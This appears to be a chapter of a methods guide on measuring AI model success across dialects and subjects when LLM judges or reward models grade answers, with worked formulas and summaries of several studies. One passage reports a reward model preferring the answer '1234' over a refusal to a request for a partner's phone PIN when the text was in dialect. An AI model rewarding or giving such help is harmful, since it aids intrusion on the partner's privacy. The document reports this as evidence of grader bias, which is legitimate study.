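Measuring a success rate requires deciding which answers are right. τ-Bench checks a database and MMLU has an answer key, but most requests to an assistant can't be checked in either way, so evaluators often use an LLM judge. In a new condition, the judge may handle the user's dialect or subject as poorly as the assistant does, and the measured gap in success rates then mixes the assistant's errors with the judge's. To separate them, evaluators need trusted labels, which are verdicts from people qualified to grade the answers. These labels are expensive, and usually scarcest for the users and subjects that evaluators know least about.

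### How a grader creates or hides a gap

A grader can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Let s be the assistant's true success rate in a condition, t the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

measured success = s · t + (1 − s) · f

The grader's excess is measured success minus true success. Like a simulator's excess, it shifts the measured gap by the difference between its values in the two conditions.

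Suppose an assistant succeeds with 80% of requests from both standard-English and dialect speakers. The grader passes 10% of wrong answers in both groups. It passes 95% of correct answers to standard-English speakers but only 85% of those to dialect speakers, perhaps because it misreads their requests. Measured success is then 78% for the first group (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10%) and 70% for the second, an 8-point gap caused entirely by grading errors.

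Grading errors can also hide a real gap in accuracy between subjects. Suppose the assistant answers 80% of cookery questions and 60% of tax questions correctly. The grader passes 95% of correct answers on both subjects, but it passes 10% of wrong answers on cookery and 40% on tax, where a confident mistake is harder to spot. Measured accuracy is then 78% on cookery and 73% on tax, so the 20-point gap appears to be 5 points.

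A grader with the same error rates for every group still distorts the accuracy gap between groups, because it wrongly passes more answers in the group with more wrong answers. If it passes a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, the measured gap is (t − f) times the true gap. With t at 90% and f at 20%, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14.

### What a validation figure leaves out

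Researchers usually check a judge by comparing some of its scores with people's. In the FABLE study of non-native English, Zhou and colleagues had two people rate 100 answers. Krippendorff's alpha between the two was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the two people's average ratings. Alpha and rank correlation are different statistics, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.55 doesn't measure how much worse the judge was than a person.

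With 100 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.40 to 0.67. The sample also mixes answers to fluent and clumsy prompts. Splitting it evenly into four levels of fluency would leave 25 answers in each, where a measured correlation of 0.55 would have a plausible range of about 0.20 to 0.78.

The main problem with correlation is that it can't detect a constant bias, however large the sample. If a judge took half a point off every answer to a clumsy prompt, its correlation with people's ratings of those answers wouldn't change, but the measured effect of fluency would be half a point too large. Evaluators studying degradation should therefore report the average difference between the judge's scores and people's in each condition.

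### Graders on dialect and on law

Some of the most direct evidence on dialect comes from reward models, which developers use in preference training to score answers in place of people. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and both answers into African American Language, their term for AAVE. On average, the models scored the preferred answer higher about 78% of the time in the original English and about 74% of the time in the dialect. Every model did worse in the dialect, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was significant for 12.

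In one example, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored the refusal higher when the text was in standard English, but scored the answer "1234" higher when the text was in dialect.

The 4-point drop is not a direct estimate of the error in grading assistants. An assistant usually replies to a dialect speaker in standard English, so a grader would see dialect only in the user's messages, whereas these reward models were also given answers in dialect. The converted text may also have been odd, since AAVE-speaking linguistics students rated sentences produced by the spelling rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

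All 17 models gave standard-English answers higher average scores than machine-converted dialect versions of the same answers. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues point out that tweets without a prompt are unlike the data that reward models learn from. Neither test therefore establishes how these models would grade a real conversation with a dialect speaker.

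The reward models also preferred a standard-English reply when the prompt was in dialect. This may not be a mistake, since the paper cites a study in which AAVE speakers rated a chatbot that used their dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Only the users can say which reply is better, so an evaluator who wants a trusted label on style has to ask them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B scored between 70 and 74 on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded answers, its grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The exam combines a specialised branch of law with a language less common than English in training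 data, so the result can't show whether the subject or the language caused the judge model's disagreement with the committee. A company testing a legal assistant in Polish would need lawyers to check the judge model in either case.

### Telling the grader who the user is

Even a judge that understands an answer sometimes can't tell whether it is good, because that depends on the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories moderately is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

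The questions were based on Reddit posts and were ones anyone might ask about health or personal finance. People with professional experience in these fields then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 factors such as income. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without information about the user. OpenAI's o3 graded the safety of every answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with the profile of a client who might have asked the question. The table shows scores averaged across the three models.

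| What the judge saw | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Low-vulnerability client | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Medium-vulnerability client | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| High-vulnerability client | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every row, so a judge without profiles would have scored them equally for all three kinds of client. The evaluator would then have found no gap, just as a simulator with no information about the user always produces a gap of zero.

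Because real users may mention their circumstances, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to the question and collected new answers. They used either the facts that professionals ranked as most important for safe advice or those that regular users of language models ranked as the ones they would be most likely to mention. For high-vulnerability clients, scores rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores the judge gave without a profile. The choice of facts made no significant difference, mainly because the two rankings were so similar. On health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

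The paper acknowledges that nobody compared the judge's scores with those of human experts. The judge might mark down any answer, even a careful one, after reading about a client's debts and illnesses. One way to check is to have a professional write an answer for that client and mix it in with the others. If the judge also gives that answer a 3, the profile is lowering its scores.

A profile can also prejudice the judge. Claude 3 Opus answered science questions differently depending on the biography in the prompt, and a judge could likewise grade the same answer differently depending on the profile. Evaluators can test for this with questions that have one right answer for everybody, because the grade for a given answer should then be the same under every profile.

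Whether to give the judge a profile also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The judge needs the user's profile to assess whether the advice would harm that user. When assessing whether the assistant behaved sensibly with the information it had, the judge should see only what the assistant saw, and should give credit for asking a question that would have revealed the danger.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

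Several methods try to estimate accuracy in a new condition without labels from that condition. The best known, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), estimates the straight line that often links classifiers' accuracy on old and new data. It does this using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, which can be calculated without labels. Baek and colleagues found that agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy.

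The method needs several models, a labelled test from the old condition, and unlabelled inputs from the new one. The evaluator first measures each model's accuracy on the old test, then counts how often each pair of models agrees in each condition. Fitting a line to the pairs gives a slope a and an intercept b:

probit(new agreement) = a · probit(old agreement) + b

The evaluator then uses the same slope and intercept to predict each model's new accuracy from its old one.

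For satellite images from later years, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, while the true accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. For a model with 80% accuracy on the old images, the agreement line predicts 75.2% accuracy on the new images, while the accuracy line gives 73.8%. The agreement line's prediction is only 1.4 points too high, and it uses no labels from the new images.

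A more elaborate version also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the new data. For any pair of models, the two lines together imply

average new probit accuracy = probit(new agreement) + a · (average old probit accuracy − probit(old agreement))

Each pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies in the new condition. Three or more models give enough equations to solve for all the accuracies, and the method uses the values that best fit all the equations.

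This version was off by an average of 1.3 points on the satellite images and 2.1 on a new collection of ImageNet-style photographs. The paper claims an error of at most 2 points wherever agreement follows a line, but the error was 3.9 points on one such dataset, CIFAR-10.2. On the tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, where accuracy doesn't follow a line, the error was 5.5 points. Agreement didn't follow a line there either (R² was 0.23), so the method at least gives a warning in such cases. A rival method based on models' confidence was off by 11.9 points on the same images.

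Agreement is a good guide to accuracy only if models make different mistakes. If they all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on wrong answers. This is why Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based methods overestimate accuracy when training data contains shortcuts. Suppose several assistants apply a well-known American rule about rental deposits to tenants in other countries. Each pair might agree as often about foreign tenants as about American ones. The fitted line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the method would predict no loss, even if accuracy had fallen from 90% to 60%. A good fit can't rule this out, because agreement is measured without knowing the correct answers.

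Assistants may be especially prone to this problem because they learn from much of the same web text. They also write free-form answers, so someone has to judge whether two answers agree, and using an LLM for this means relying on a grader again. The main experiments used image classifiers, and the match between the two lines held only for neural networks. For assistants, agreement is safest to use only as a warning sign. If models that usually agree start to disagree about a new group's requests, at least some of them must be giving worse answers, but continued agreement isn't evidence that the answers are still good.

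### Ranking conditions without labels

An evaluator with a limited budget may need to know only which conditions are likely to be worst, to collect labels there first. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, tested whether a second model can produce such a ranking. They ran a classifier on texts from one domain, such as tweets from Houston, and recorded its mistakes. They used these records to train a second model, the error predictor, to predict whether the classifier would label a given text correctly. They then applied the error predictor to texts from other domains and estimated the classifier's accuracy in each domain as the share of texts it was predicted to label correctly.

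One dataset had over 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, which the classifier had to label as offensive or not. The other had Amazon reviews from 15 product categories, which the classifier had to label as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Error predictor | Cities | Product categories |
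|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.625 | 0.392 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.527 | −0.086 |
| RoBERTa | 0.419 | −0.057 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.314 | −0.139 |
| Simple linear model | 0.126 | 0.346 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.635 means the predictor orders roughly 73% of city pairs correctly. That is useful for deciding which cities to examine first. But the best predictor for cities was useless for product categories, and without labels an evaluator can't tell whether a predictor is working.

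According to Rammouz and colleagues, success requires that the domains really differ in accuracy and that the predicted mistakes match the real ones. True accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points between cities but only 1.5 between product categories, so small errors in the estimates scrambled the ranking of product categories. When the researchers artificially widened the differences, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. This helps anyone looking for serious degradation, because large gaps are easier to detect.

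The second condition is harder to check. The most accurate error predictors were right 82.5% of the time on tweets and 73.4% on reviews. But the classifiers were right about 81% and 70% of the time, so a predictor that always guessed "correct" would have done nearly as well while giving every domain the same score. An evaluator should therefore check how well the predictor separates right answers from wrong ones and ignore its overall accuracy. Both tests also involved sorting texts into two or three categories, which is much simpler than judging an assistant's reply.

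### Signals inside the model

An evaluator can also look for signs of error in an open model's internal activity. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of doing this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In one of the researchers' five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two others, which takes two comparisons. To find the part of the model's activity that holds the result of a comparison, they first copy activity from one prompt into another and check that the answer changes as it should. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, then copies that part from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. If those answers change in the way the model's answer to the new prompt implies, the model is probably still using the procedure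 that worked before, and its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

Each method's score is the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one (the AUC-ROC), so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The price task shows how easily an error detector can fail in new conditions. A simple classifier trained on the model's activity at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar prompts. When the prices changed from dollars to lira, it scored 0.627, although the model's own accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%. Using the model's confidence to predict whether its answer was correct scored 0.793 before the change and 0.631 after it. Counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856, and it was the best method in eight of the study's ten shifted settings.

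The method requires an understanding of how the model does the task and access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial assistants. It worked best on tasks with a clear procedure. On familiar MMLU questions, which range from law to algebra and share little beyond their format, it did slightly worse than plain confidence scores (0.785 against 0.810). There is no known internal procedure to check when a user asks for help with a deposit letter.

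A high AUC-ROC also doesn't give a success rate. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and AUC-ROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. To estimate the share of correct answers, an evaluator would have to choose a cut-off score, and the right cut-off may differ between conditions. For now, the method is more useful for choosing which answers a person should check.

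### Correcting the grader with a small labelled sample

None of these methods removes the need for labels in the new condition, but a judge can make a small number of them go further. The evaluator runs the judge on every conversation, then draws a random sample from each condition for people to grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. In each condition,

corrected success = judge's pass rate on all conversations + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the labelled sample

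In the earlier example of a false dialect gap, the shop has 1,000 conversations from each group, and the judge passes 78% for standard-English speakers and 70% for dialect speakers. People grade 100 of each group's conversations. In the standard-English sample, they pass 80 and the judge passes 78, so the corrected rate is 78 + 2 = 80%. In the dialect sample, they pass 80 and the judge passes 70, so the corrected rate is 70 + 10 = 80%, and the gap disappears. If the shop had measured the judge's error only on its familiar customers and added 2 points to both rates, the false 8-point gap would have remained.

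The labelled sample has to be random, because grading only the conversations that look suspicious would make the judge seem worse than it is. Graders also need to be familiar with the user group or domain being tested, so dialect speakers should help grade dialect conversations, and lawyers should grade legal answers. If two graders independently label some of the same conversations, their agreement shows how reliable the labels are.

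The judge may save less work than hoped. In the dialect sample, its grades differ from the human labels on 14 of 100 conversations: it fails 12 correct answers and passes 2 wrong ones. If the conversations are independent, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±7.1 points, compared with ±7.8 using the 100 human labels alone. If the grades differed on only 4 conversations, the margin would be about ±4.5. A pilot sample of labels will therefore show whether the judge is worth running.

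With 100 labels from each group, the gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about ±8.8 points, so the shop could easily miss a real difference of 5 points. With 400 labels each, the margin falls to about ±4.8. Label-free rankings can help the shop decide which conditions should get more of the labels, as long as every condition gets some.

An evaluator can instead correct with the judge's two error rates, by solving the formula for measured success:

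s = (measured success − f) / (t − f)

For dialect speakers this gives (70 − 10) / (85 − 10) = 80%, the same answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimate of success and has a version for judges that are more reliable on some kinds of output than others. But the rates are hard to measure in small samples. The dialect sample has only 20 wrong answers, and the judge passing 2 of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%. If t and f are close together, dividing by their difference also magnifies any measurement error.

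Either correction can become inaccurate when the assistant or the judge changes. For example, a new version of the assistant may make subtler mistakes, which the judge passes more often, so the evaluator should label a fresh sample in each condition after any change to either one.
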